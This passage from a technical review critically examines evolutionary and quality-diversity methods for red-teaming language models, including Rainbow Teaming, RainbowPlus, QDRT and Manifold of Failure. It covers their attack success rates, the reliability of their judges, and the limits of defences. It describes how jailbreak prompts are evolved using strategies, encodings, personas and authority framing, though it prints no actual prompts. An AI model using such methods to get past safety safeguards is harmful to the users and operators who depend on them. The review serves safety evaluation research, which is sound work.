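Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard's score could replace the judge's comparisons. The final success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, so the search had exploited quirks of the classifier. The score also cannot exceed 1, and a cell hardly changes once its score gets close to that limit.

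### What a success rate of 92% means

The team ran the search for 2,000 iterations, three times per model. The attack success rate is the share of prompts in the final archive that draw an unsafe response. As judged by GPT-4, it was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 also had rates of at least 90%. Each iteration handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run generates at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells.

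Four of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand and called 70% of them unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. They agreed with GPT-4 about as often (81%) as with one another (83%).

Judges disagree much more about whether a response carries out a specific harmful request. In a second experiment, the team evolved 1,000 prompts for 100 such requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench and gave the model four chances to answer each prompt. Llama Guard counted 66 successes across 41 of the requests, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8 across 7. A 92% rate therefore means that nearly every cell holds a prompt that drew some unsafe response, which is much easier to achieve than getting the model to carry out a specific harmful request.

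Two simpler searches did worse on Llama 2. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Borrowing prompts from other cells therefore helps, as it did in the dog example.

Removing the wording filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the prompts' average overlap in wording from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search was reusing a few very effective prompts in many cells, so one attack family can fill a large part of the grid. The filter makes the wording more varied, but it can't ensure that the prompts work in different ways.

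The team also tried each archive on other models, again with four chances per prompt and with Llama Guard as the judge:

| Archive evolved against | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

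Prompts evolved against the two Llama models often worked on the others, but those evolved against Mistral and Vicuna rarely worked on the Llama models. An archive from a weakly defended model may be filled with little more than requests that a better defended model refuses, so a full archive is weak evidence of any particular weakness.

### Fine-tuning on evolved prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the archives to make Llama 2-chat 7B safer. They evolved 15 archives against it, with 1,500 prompts in total, and used 12 of the archives for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A larger Llama 2 model wrote a refusal for each prompt, and the 7B model learned to give such refusals.

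| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the other three archives, GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, Llama Guard as judge | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| New 2,000-iteration search, GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 39% |

The 300 held-out prompts behind the 0.3% figure came from the same search against the same untuned model as the training prompts, so many were probably similar to them. The new search could adapt to the tuned model, and it still found a successful prompt for 39% of the archive. Anyone who tests a repaired model only on stored attacks will overestimate the repair. The study doesn't establish whether the new successes belong to new attack families or to old ones that survived the training.

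Fine-tuning barely changed the model's scores on two tests of knowledge and arithmetic, and its helpfulness score from a reward model fell only slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these tests measures whether the model started refusing harmless requests written in slang or as role play. It may have, because the AlexNet retrained on fooling images also rejected most recognisable pictures in the same style.

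### Keeping several prompts in each cell

Keeping only one elite per cell leaves an analyst little to compare. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. A new prompt enters if a small version of Llama Guard puts the probability that the response to it is unsafe above 0.6, regardless of what the cell already contains. The program can score a whole batch at once, whereas pairwise comparisons would multiply as the cells filled up.

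Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming on four models, starting from six sets of harmful questions. To make the archives comparable, they took only the best prompt from each RainbowPlus cell. In one test on Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus succeeded with 95.55% of its prompts and Rainbow Teaming with 54.36%. In another, on Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 89.04% and 2.84%. The full RainbowPlus archive for Ministral held an average of 10,418 prompts instead of 100, with about the same variety of wording. On the HarmBench benchmark, RainbowPlus averaged 81.1% across 12 models, 3.9 points more than the next best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, and took about a ninth of the time.

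The hundredfold increase in prompts follows from the storage rule, because Rainbow Teaming can't keep more than 100. The difference in success rates is harder to interpret. Rainbow Teaming did far worse here than in its original study, where the mutator had 70 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. RainbowPlus also generates 20 candidates in each iteration, so limiting both methods to 1,000 iterations is fair only if Rainbow Teaming could make as many queries.

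RainbowPlus's advantage may also be inflated because it selects prompts with one version of Llama Guard and a larger version decides whether they succeeded. A test in Rainbow Teaming showed that selecting on a Llama Guard score can increase attack success as judged by Llama Guard while reducing it as judged by GPT-4. Scoring the prompts with an unrelated judge would show how much of the advantage is real.

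### Training specialist attackers

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, evolve the models that write the prompts. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Their method, QDRT, uses reinforcement learning to train four copies of the small language model GPT-2. Each copy specialises in some of the 11 attack styles, across 14 risk categories. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each copy those it produces most readily.

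In each step, an attacker receives a risk category c and a style s and writes a prompt x, to which the target model gives a response y. The reward is the average over possible responses of:

> reward = p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

The three factors are the judges' estimated probabilities that the response falls in the requested risk category, that the prompt has the requested style and that the response is unsafe. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. With the same first and third factors, an attacker that writes a prompt in the wrong style, with p(s | x) = 0.05, would get only 0.036. This counteracts the collapse that Tava measured in attackers rewarded only for success, but only between cells, because an attacker can still repeat one trick within a cell.

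Unlike Rainbow Teaming, QDRT measures the category and style of each finished prompt. Wang and colleagues applied the same labelling to all the methods they compared. The grid has 154 cells, so the highest possible QD-score is 154. The table gives the QD-score, followed by coverage:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
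| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

Ruby Teaming adds a memory of successful attacks to Rainbow Teaming. REINFORCE is plain reinforcement learning. GFlowNets train an attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, which preserves more variety.

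QDRT's lead comes mostly from filling more cells. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average fitness on Llama of 0.69 for QDRT, 0.70 for GFlowNets and 0.72 for REINFORCE. QDRT has the lowest average of the three on Gemma and the highest on Qwen. Its reward depends on matching requested cells, so it should cover many of them.

GPT-4.1 assigned the style labels. As a check, Wang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. QDRT's scores fell by 2% to 10%, but it stayed ahead of GFlowNets and REINFORCE on all three targets, so its lead doesn't depend on using GPT-4.1 to label styles. It may still depend on the list of styles, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and the check left the safety scores unchanged.

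### Would trying every combination work as well?

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves named strategies instead of free text. Each candidate specifies one of six strategies, an optional second strategy, a persona and one of six encodings (ways of respelling or disguising the text, with no encoding as one option). Fixed templates turn these choices into a prompt. The archive sorts prompts by main strategy, encoding and six ranges of length, which makes 216 cells.

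This representation has a clear advantage for an analyst, who can read the strategy directly from the candidate. But it also makes the search space very small. There are only 36 pairs of strategy and encoding. With a population of 30 over 30 generations, the search makes up to 900 evaluations per model, enough to test every pair 25 times. Even with the optional second strategy, there are only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and the same budget would cover each about four times. (This leaves out the personas, whose number Mitra doesn't give.)

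Trying every combination in this core space should find the best one at least as reliably as evolution, and it would give a better profile of the model. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells. In the heat map, a dark area can mean "unexplored or consistently refused configurations", which have opposite implications for a defender. A complete table with repeated trials would distinguish the two. It would also show whether a strategy and an encoding reinforce each other, as Mitra believes, or each raise the success rate separately. The study has no exhaustive or random baseline. Evolution would be easier to justify if the candidates contained free text or long conversations, because nobody could list all the options.

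### How far the fitness supports the model profiles

Mitra reports a distinct profile for each of four models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reached a fitness of 0.8 for two of the six strategies, but had only one of those strategies in common. Mitra suggests that these two models have different safety architectures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.4 for all six strategies, while Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, scored 1.0 for all six.

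The fitness scores can't support a conclusion that strong. A program searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and assigns 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for compliance. Two of the profiles depend on a score of 0.8, which the method description doesn't define. Every prompt also contains the same placeholder request, which names no particular harm, so a model can comply without producing anything dangerous. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the program misclassified about 12%, mostly by counting ambiguous replies as refusals.

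Claude's uniform score of 0.4 is especially hard to interpret. According to Mitra, these replies acknowledged the scenario and then steered away from it without giving restricted content, which many people would call a refusal. So the difference between 0.4 and 0 may reflect how politely a model declines. The profiles are reasonable evidence that the models word their replies differently under different strategies, but weak evidence about where each model would cause harm.

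Mitra's next study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), directly tests how much this matters. Mitra ran a similar search against four generations of Google's Gemma models, using 400 specific harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The first version of the study counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, but the November 2026 revision also requires the reply to be harmful.

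| Share of replies | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved prompts, not refused | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Evolved prompts, harmful | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Original requests, harmful | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Counting every non-refusal as a success inflated the success rate by a factor of two to three, although the models' ranking stayed the same. The profiles by type of harm changed much more. Copyright requests succeeded 100% of the time in every generation under the old count, but 16% to 34% of the time under the revised one. The first study's profiles use the same kind of count, with a cruder judge.

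When Mitra tried each archive on the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts drew a harmful reply, while 14% to 52% avoided a refusal. The old count had overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. These rates are far below those in Rainbow Teaming, but the two studies used different judges, and Rainbow Teaming allowed four attempts.

Even the stricter count depends on which model is the judge. In an audit, a larger Llama model confirmed 34 of the 46 replies that the smaller one had labeled harmful. After correcting for chance, the two judges agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the audit contained few replies that the smaller judge had labeled harmless.

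The last row of the table gives the results without evolution, but the comparison favours the evolved archives. Each run made 10,000 evaluations and kept the best prompt per cell, whereas the baseline sent each request once, with no strategy or encoding. An exhaustive baseline was feasible here too, since testing every strategy and encoding on all 400 requests would take 14,400 evaluations, less than one and a half times as many as a run. It would show how much selection and mutation contribute.

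### Groups that form during the search

All these methods need someone to choose the categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, let groups form from the prompts as they appear. Their method, ToxSearch-S, looks for prompts with toxic responses and calls its groups species. The fittest prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if their distance is below 0.25, and otherwise it waits in a reserve, where it can later help to found a new species. The distance is:

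> d = 0.7 × (1 − cos) / 2 + 0.3 × r

Here cos is the similarity between the two prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing each prompt's meaning. It is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. The other term, r, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the responses differ on eight toxicity scores.

Suppose cos is 0.6. If the responses are similar, with r = 0.1, the distance is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17 and the prompt joins. If r is 0.5, the distance is 0.29 and it doesn't. If cos is below about 0.29, the first term alone exceeds 0.25, so a prompt can't join a leader whose text is very different, even if the model fails on both in exactly the same way.

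In the first experiment, with five runs of 50 generations, the highest toxicity was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without them. A larger comparison did not repeat this advantage. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) gave ToxSearch-S, the version without species and RainbowPlus about 1,000 evaluations each, over seven runs. Peak toxicity did not differ significantly, and ToxSearch-S had the lowest median. RainbowPlus found prompts that varied more in meaning, while ToxSearch-S found more separate clusters.

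The same study gives a reason to be cautious about counting species as weaknesses. Splitting the work across four parallel processes made the search about 3.2 times faster and left peak toxicity statistically unchanged, but it produced significantly more species. The target model was the same, so the extra species can't be extra weaknesses, and they arose from the order in which the program added new prompts. The topics of the most toxic species also varied from run to run.

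Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, examined how much the groups depend on the method that forms them. They compared two measures of text similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model that estimates whether each prompt logically implies the other. They also compared two grouping rules. The leader rule requires each prompt to be close to its group's leader. DBSCAN links prompts in chains, so it can group prompts A and C because both are close to prompt B, even if A and C are far from each other.

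They first grouped a fixed set of 3,139 prompts and then ran new searches of 2,000 evaluations, ten for each combination:

| Similarity | Rule | Species in the fixed set | Off-topic members | Median fitness, top 50 in new searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 0.14% | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Chain | 167 | 1.7% | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 6.6% | 0.63 |
| Implication | Chain | 10 | 80.6% | 0.80 |

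The same prompts formed anywhere from 10 to 463 species. In the last row, one species held 96% of the prompts that belonged to a species, yet searches with this method tied for the highest fitness. The differences in fitness between the two rules were too uncertain to rank them, since both 95% intervals included zero. Neither rule consistently kept the best prompts more varied.

The off-topic figures measure how well a species keeps to one subject, not how well it captures an attack family. If one framing works for both fraud and hacking, a species containing both would count as badly mixed, even though it might be a true family. Nothing indicates that the large mixed species were families of this kind. In the new searches, many high-scoring prompts from the last method were variants of a few starting requests.

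### Fixed grids or learned groups?

The main argument for a fixed grid is that its cells mean the same thing in every run. Samvelyan and colleagues could compare 92% with 39% because they tested the tuned model on the same 100 combinations as the original, and Mitra could follow one type of harm across four generations of Gemma. Learned groups can't be compared this way, because if one model produces 55 species and another 89, the two sets may not correspond. The appeal of a common grid also explains why *T-MAP* (2026) applies one to agents that use tools.

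The drawback is that the grid has no category for a family outside its list. Samvelyan and colleagues describe the fixed categories as a limitation, and Shelar and Desell developed ToxSearch-S partly in response to it. A prompt that works in an unlisted way is filed under the style that the mutator was targeting or that the judge picks as closest, so the grid doesn't show that a family is missing. QDRT's style judge, for example, must choose one of the 11 styles, with no "other" option. Adding one would at least show how many successful prompts fit the list badly.

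Learned groups could reveal such a family, but only if its members resemble each other in the measure used to group them. In the incremental study, that measure uses only the prompt's text, and Shelar and Desell state that it doesn't establish that the model behaves differently. ToxSearch-S also includes the model's responses in its measure, but two equally toxic responses can have different causes.

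The published comparisons don't settle the dispute, because each method does best on a measure close to its own design. QDRT covers the most cells of a grid that it is rewarded for covering, and ToxSearch-S finds the most clusters among text embeddings, which largely determine its species. A fairer test would omit one known family from the grid's list of styles and check whether an analyst could recover it with either method.

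An analyst could also combine the two approaches by keeping the grid for comparing models and looking for learned groups among the successful prompts, especially groups that cross several cells. Such a group would be a candidate family, and removing the suspected framing from its prompts would test whether their success depends on that framing.

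## Mapping which kinds of prompt make a language model fail

The attack styles in Rainbow Teaming's grid have no natural order, so neighbouring cells are no more alike than distant ones. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the named styles with two scales. One measures how indirectly a prompt asks for harmful content, and the other how strongly it claims authority or permission. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 in 25 steps, which gives MAP-Elites an archive of 625 cells. If a model fails across a block of neighbouring cells, an analyst learns what kind of prompt causes failures, in addition to finding individual prompts that do.

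The team mapped Meta's Llama-3-8B and two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini. Each search started from 100 varied prompts and ran for 15,000 queries. In each iteration, GPT-5-Mini rewrote a stored prompt and scored the new version on the two scales. The target model then answered the new prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 judged the answer for ten categories of harm.

The resulting harm score, which the team calls Alignment Deviation, also runs from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to the judges' votes and to the probabilities they assign:

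> score = 0.5 × vote + 0.5 × mean probability

A cell counts as failing if its elite scores above 0.5. The search also requires a minimum score of 0.05 to fill an empty cell, which affects how the maps should be read.

### Three very different maps

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 394 (63.0%) | 227 (36.3%) | 452 (72.3%) |
| Failing cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
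| Failing share of filled cells | 93.9% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Mean score | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

Munshi and colleagues describe Llama's map as a high plateau, GPT-OSS's as rugged terrain with peaks and valleys, and GPT-5-Mini's as a flat plain at about 0.5. They take the last to be the ideal result, a model whose map is well covered and safe everywhere. (They also write that GPT-5-Mini has the lowest QD-score, but their own figures put it above GPT-OSS, because its many middling cells add up.)

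Like the success rates in Rainbow Teaming, the 93.9% for Llama describes the best prompt in each cell, not prompts in general. The 15,000 queries average about 38 tries for each of the 394 cells. If every prompt had only a one in ten chance of drawing a harmful reply, 98% of cells would contain a failure after 38 independent tries.

The empty cells on GPT-OSS's map are also ambiguous. Munshi and colleagues suggest that large parts of the space resist the search's mutations. However, a prompt's position depends on its wording and not on the target's reply, so a given cell should be about equally easy to reach whichever model is under test. Random prompts filled 33 cells on Llama and 31 on GPT-5-Mini but only 5 on GPT-OSS. If the same entry rule applied to random prompts, the likely reason is that most of GPT-OSS's replies scored below 0.05, which kept the prompts out of the archive. Many of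 its empty cells would then be places where the search tried a prompt and the model firmly refused, rather than places the search never reached.

### How the other searches compared

The team gave four other searches the same budget of 15,000 queries. PAIR has an attacking model refine a prompt in response to the target's replies. TAP does the same along several branches and prunes the weak ones. GCG, a white-box method, uses gradients to optimise a string of added text, and the fourth search simply samples prompts at random. These are the shares of cells filled, followed by the number of failing cells:

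| Search | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0%, 370 | 36.3%, 146 | 72.3%, 0 |
| PAIR | 61.4%, 291 | 63.2%, 73 | 58.6%, 0 |
| TAP | 41.8%, 255 | 25.6%, 68 | 30.1%, 0 |
| GCG | 7.2%, 173 | 34.7%, 0 | – |
| Random | 5.3%, 30 | 0.8%, 3 | 5.0%, 0 |

On Llama, PAIR filled almost as much of the map as MAP-Elites, although it isn't designed for coverage. On GPT-OSS, PAIR filled more cells than MAP-Elites (395 against 227) but found half as many failing ones (73 against 146). Munshi and colleagues emphasise the density of failures, which was 64.3% of filled cells for MAP-Elites and 18.5% for PAIR. But a method can raise its density by storing fewer harmless prompts, so the number of failing cells is better evidence for MAP-Elites.

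The entry of 173 failing cells for GCG on Llama can't be right, because GCG filled only 7.2% of that map, which is 45 cells. The 173 may be a number of prompts instead.

Munshi and colleagues also replace the harm score with a toxicity classifier. Coverage hardly changes, but the mean score drops, which they attribute to the classifier missing harmful content in a neutral or technical tone. That explanation is plausible, but I would not rely on the exact figures, because the mean falls by 22% on all three models, which is remarkably uniform for separate searches on such different targets.

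### Why did every search stop at exactly 0.50?

No method got GPT-5-Mini above 0.50, which is also the weight in the scoring formula and the threshold that a failure has to exceed. Munshi and colleagues read this as a hard ceiling that reflects a stronger kind of alignment. They may be right, but the coincidence should be investigated.

A model that refused everything should score near 0, as GPT-OSS does in its valleys. GPT-5-Mini's elites average 0.47 and none exceeds 0.50, so at least 86% must score above 0.30. Either the 452 responses the judges scored were not all clean refusals, or the formula gave refusals about half marks.

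The formula offers at least two ways to get exactly 0.50, shown here with invented verdicts:

| Verdicts | Vote | Mean probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges see clear harm | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both see none | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| One sees clear harm, the other none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The votes and the probabilities contradict each other | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The third row assumes the vote is the share of judges who see a failure. If one judge reliably objected to GPT-5-Mini's cautious discussions of a harmful topic and the other never did, the map would show 0.50 everywhere, whatever prompts the search tried.

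A later experiment makes disagreement between two judges a less likely explanation. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, ran a much smaller search on GPT-5-Mini with GPT-4.1 as the only judge, and the highest score was again exactly 0.50. The contradiction in the fourth row could still explain the score, as could a judge that habitually gives 0.50 to hedged answers.

On GPT-OSS, GCG's 217 filled cells also peaked at exactly 0.50, although MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP all reached 1.00. The 0.50 ceiling therefore can't be peculiar to GPT-5-Mini's training. It looks more like the highest score that a certain type of reply can get, and GPT-5-Mini may produce that type of reply almost everywhere.

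All of this is inference, and the ceiling could still be genuine if GPT-5-Mini's replies were always mildly problematic and never worse. Recomputing the stored scores with a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would test this without new queries. If the ceiling moved to 0.3 or 0.7, the cause would be a conflict between votes and probabilities. If it stayed at 0.50, people would have to read a sample of the replies to find out what that score represents.

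Even if the ceiling is real, the count of zero failing cells depends heavily on the threshold, because nearly every cell scores at or just below it. In the smaller search, Bhatt and colleagues set the threshold at 0.30, and 7 of the 14 filled cells counted as failures. On the original map, the same threshold would raise the share of filled cells that fail from 0% to at least 86%. This null result also applies only to the searches and budget that produced it.

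### How far to trust the judges

The choice of judge and cutoff can change how models compare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same set of replies from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B under the GCG attack. By human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% to Llama-3, nearly a tie. A HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look weaker (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look weaker (3.5% against 7.7%), mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the difference under the moderation tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

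The cutoff's effect depended on how many scores lay near it. With a judge that rated replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5 did. A judge that used a scale from 0 to 10 put nearly all its scores at one end or the other, so moving its cutoff changed little. GPT-5-Mini's map is about the worst case, because most of its scores are close to the cutoff.

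Judges can flag harmless replies or miss harmful ones, and the two errors would distort different maps. The failing cells that *Manifold of Failure* found on Llama and GPT-OSS may include false alarms, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts also keeps those the judges scored too high by mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed about only 1,437 of them. On a balanced sample of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Averaging the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

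Those are deliberately hard cases, since every reply had already fooled or convinced one judge. None of the judges was Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4.1. The result still undermines the idea that a second judge is a sufficient safeguard. Munshi and colleagues call human validation an important next step.

GPT-5-Mini's map is more likely to miss failures. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks over several turns, argues that a judge with safety training may score too conservatively and undercount successful attacks. It also flags every round in which the same model is both judge and target. Munshi and colleagues avoided that overlap but had a similar one.

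### One model as target, rewriter and mapmaker

GPT-5-Mini rewrote the prompts for every target, including itself. A safety-trained model may refuse to write certain prompts or tone them down, which would weaken the search against all three targets. When GPT-5-Mini is also the target, the prompts it won't write may also be the ones it would mishandle. Testing the same target with a different rewriter would show whether this matters.

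It also places prompts on the map, which affects how the map looks even more directly. Munshi and colleagues noticed horizontal bands on the maps, where the harm score changes abruptly within a narrow range of claimed authority. They conclude that models have discrete thresholds for recognising authority.

The scorer alone could produce such bands. Language models asked for a number between 0 and 1 tend to return some values more often than others. If GPT-5-Mini often answers 0.8 and rarely 0.77, some rows will receive many prompts and others hardly any, and a row with more prompts has more chances at a high score.

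Some evidence for this comes from the team's second set of maps, which covers five more models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. They list the twelve cells with the highest average scores among those where all five models failed. These twelve lie in only five of the 25 rows and five of the 25 columns. A threshold for authority could explain the clustering in rows, but not the similar clustering along the indirectness scale. A tendency to give certain numbers when placing prompts would explain both. One could check this by having another model, or people, place the same prompts again and seeing whether the bands move.

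### Lucky elites

Even with perfect judges, luck can inflate the scores, as it probably did in MADRID's football archive. The targets ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their replies vary between attempts, so a prompt can enter the archive because of one unusual reply.

Robotics researchers have studied this problem for years. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the archive that MAP-Elites returns under noise "illusory" because measuring every elite again may produce a substantially different archive. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-evaluated the elites on simulated robots and found that many had scored well only by luck.

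Noise in the descriptors also distorts the map, because a candidate placed in the wrong cell can fill one where no candidate belongs. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), an archive built with one evaluation per candidate held 2,937 solutions, and one built with five held 1,957. The size of the effect may be quite different for prompts than for robot swarms, but single measurements should still make a map look fuller and its peak scores look higher than they really are. Replaying each elite ten times would replace its one high score with a failure rate.

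### Can a defence that rewrites prompts clear the map?

Munshi and colleagues also claim that no continuous defence can remove the failing regions. These defences change a prompt before the model sees it, for instance by paraphrasing it, and a continuous one turns similar prompts into similar prompts. Bhatt and colleagues supply the proof and checked it in the proof assistant Lean, so the logic is not in doubt, but the proof's conditions may not hold for real models.

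Suppose the defence D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave unchanged some prompt z on the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, where the harm score f(z) equals the threshold τ. This alone matters little, because the rule used for the maps doesn't count a score of exactly 0.5 as a failure.

To get actual failures, the proof looks at an unsafe prompt x near z. Let K be the most by which the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts. Then the defence can't carry x very far:

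> distance from x to D(x) ≤ (K + 1) × distance from x to z

Let ℓ be the fastest rate at which the harm score changes along the moves that the defence makes. The defence can then lower the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1) times its distance from z. If the score climbs away from the boundary with a slope G, some prompts stay unsafe whenever:

> G > ℓ(K + 1)

Failures survive if harm rises faster than the defence can reduce it. This condition is demanding, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that no prompt can satisfy it when the score changes as fast along the defence's moves as it does anywhere else.

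*Manifold of Failure* reports a margin of 0.375 for G and a defence constant K of 13.14. Putting these into the condition gives:

> ℓ < 0.375 / 14.14 ≈ 0.027

The paper estimates only an upper bound for ℓ, 6.75, which is about 250 times too large to establish this. The true value might be below 0.027, but the estimate gives no evidence that it is. The proof also needs a slope, whereas the margin of 0.375 is a height above the threshold. If the steepest slope on the map were 6.75, ℓ would only need to be below about 0.48, but the paper is still far from showing that.

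Bhatt and colleagues also give Llama a slope of about 5, a path constant of about 1 and a K of 1. These values meet the condition, because 5 is greater than 2. But they describe a hypothetical defence that moves each prompt to the nearest safe one, and K is assumed, not measured. If K is 13.14 instead of 1, the right-hand side becomes 14.14 and the condition fails.

It is also doubtful that the score varies continuously across the map. On a map that Bhatt and colleagues made for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the steepest slope was 23.63. Neighbouring cells are about 0.04 apart, so the score must jump by roughly 0.95 from one cell to the next, nearly its whole range. They reply that a continuous surface can always be drawn through a finite set of scores. That's true, but its slope between the measured points is then an assumption. If the jump is real, the steepest slope would keep growing on a finer grid.

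On this map, they simulated defences that shift a prompt towards safety by a limited number of cells. Of the 66 failing cells, 55 still failed when the limit was one cell, 29 when it was three, 3 when it was five and none when it was eight. These defences aren't continuous, so they don't contradict the theorem, but they show how easily a defence can fall outside it. In the one test of a smooth defence where the condition held, the theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did. That defence moved prompts almost parallel to the contour lines, at 89.5° to the downhill direction, so it barely moved them towards safety.

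For practical purposes the measured results on Llama are more useful than the bound:

| Defence | Failing cells that still failed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text | 76.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 70.0% |
| Constitutional rewriting, which follows written principles | 27.3% |

None of the three defences removed every failing cell from the map. The first two barely helped, but constitutional rewriting removed nearly three quarters of the failing cells. The figures cover only these three defences, so they don't show that 27.3% is the lowest a defence could reach. A perplexity filter that blocks a prompt outright isn't continuous, and Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such filters from their theorem, along with safety training and checks on the model's output.

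Some of the drop may not be due to the defences. An elite that scored high partly by luck will often score lower when it is tried again, so the fair comparison is with the same prompts replayed without any defence. If 10% of the cells stopped counting as failures in that replay, the paraphraser's real effect would be closer to 20 points than 30.

### Ranking models from three runs

Munshi and colleagues ran the search three times on each of the five additional models, which gives only a very rough idea of the spread. The usual 95% interval for an average of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side. If a model's coverage had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (an invented figure), the interval would extend more than 12 points each way, and two models 10 points apart could easily swap ranks.

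Even if all three runs on one model find more failing cells than all three on another, that is weak evidence that the models differ. Two identical models would produce such a split with probability 2 in 20, or 10%. Five models make ten pairs, so one such split would be unsurprising. A large gap, like the one between Llama-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, may well be real, but a ranking of similar models would not be reliable.

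The same caution applies to where models fail. For each pair of models, Munshi and colleagues divided the number of filled cells the two share by the number filled for at least one of them. The results ranged from 0.48 for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to 0.69 for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The researchers treat values of 0.60 or more as a sign of transferable failures.

Two unrelated maps would overlap a good deal by chance. If each filled 60% of the grid at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.43, and at 70% it would be about 0.54, close to most of the reported figures. Because one model rewrote and placed all the prompts, some cells are also easier to fill than others whatever the target, which raises the overlap further. As with the maps of vulnerable pixels, there is no baseline showing how much two runs on the same model overlap.

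## Searching for attack algorithms instead of single attacks

The searches described so far evolved inputs, such as images, roads, starting positions and prompts, or trained a model to write them. A search can also look for the program that produces the attacks, but this is still unusual. Dong and colleagues compare eight representative evolutionary attacks, all of which evolve an input, a document or a change to one.

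A candidate is now a program A that takes a model f and an ordinary input x and returns an attack. Its fitness is its average performance over a set of models and inputs:

> F(A) = average of score( A(f, x) ) over the chosen f and x

Scoring a program once therefore means running a full attack on every model and input in the set. With 8,000 queries for each of eight images, one score takes up to 64,000 queries, so the search must try few programs, reject most of them early or use a target that needs very little compute per query.

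### What a program can express

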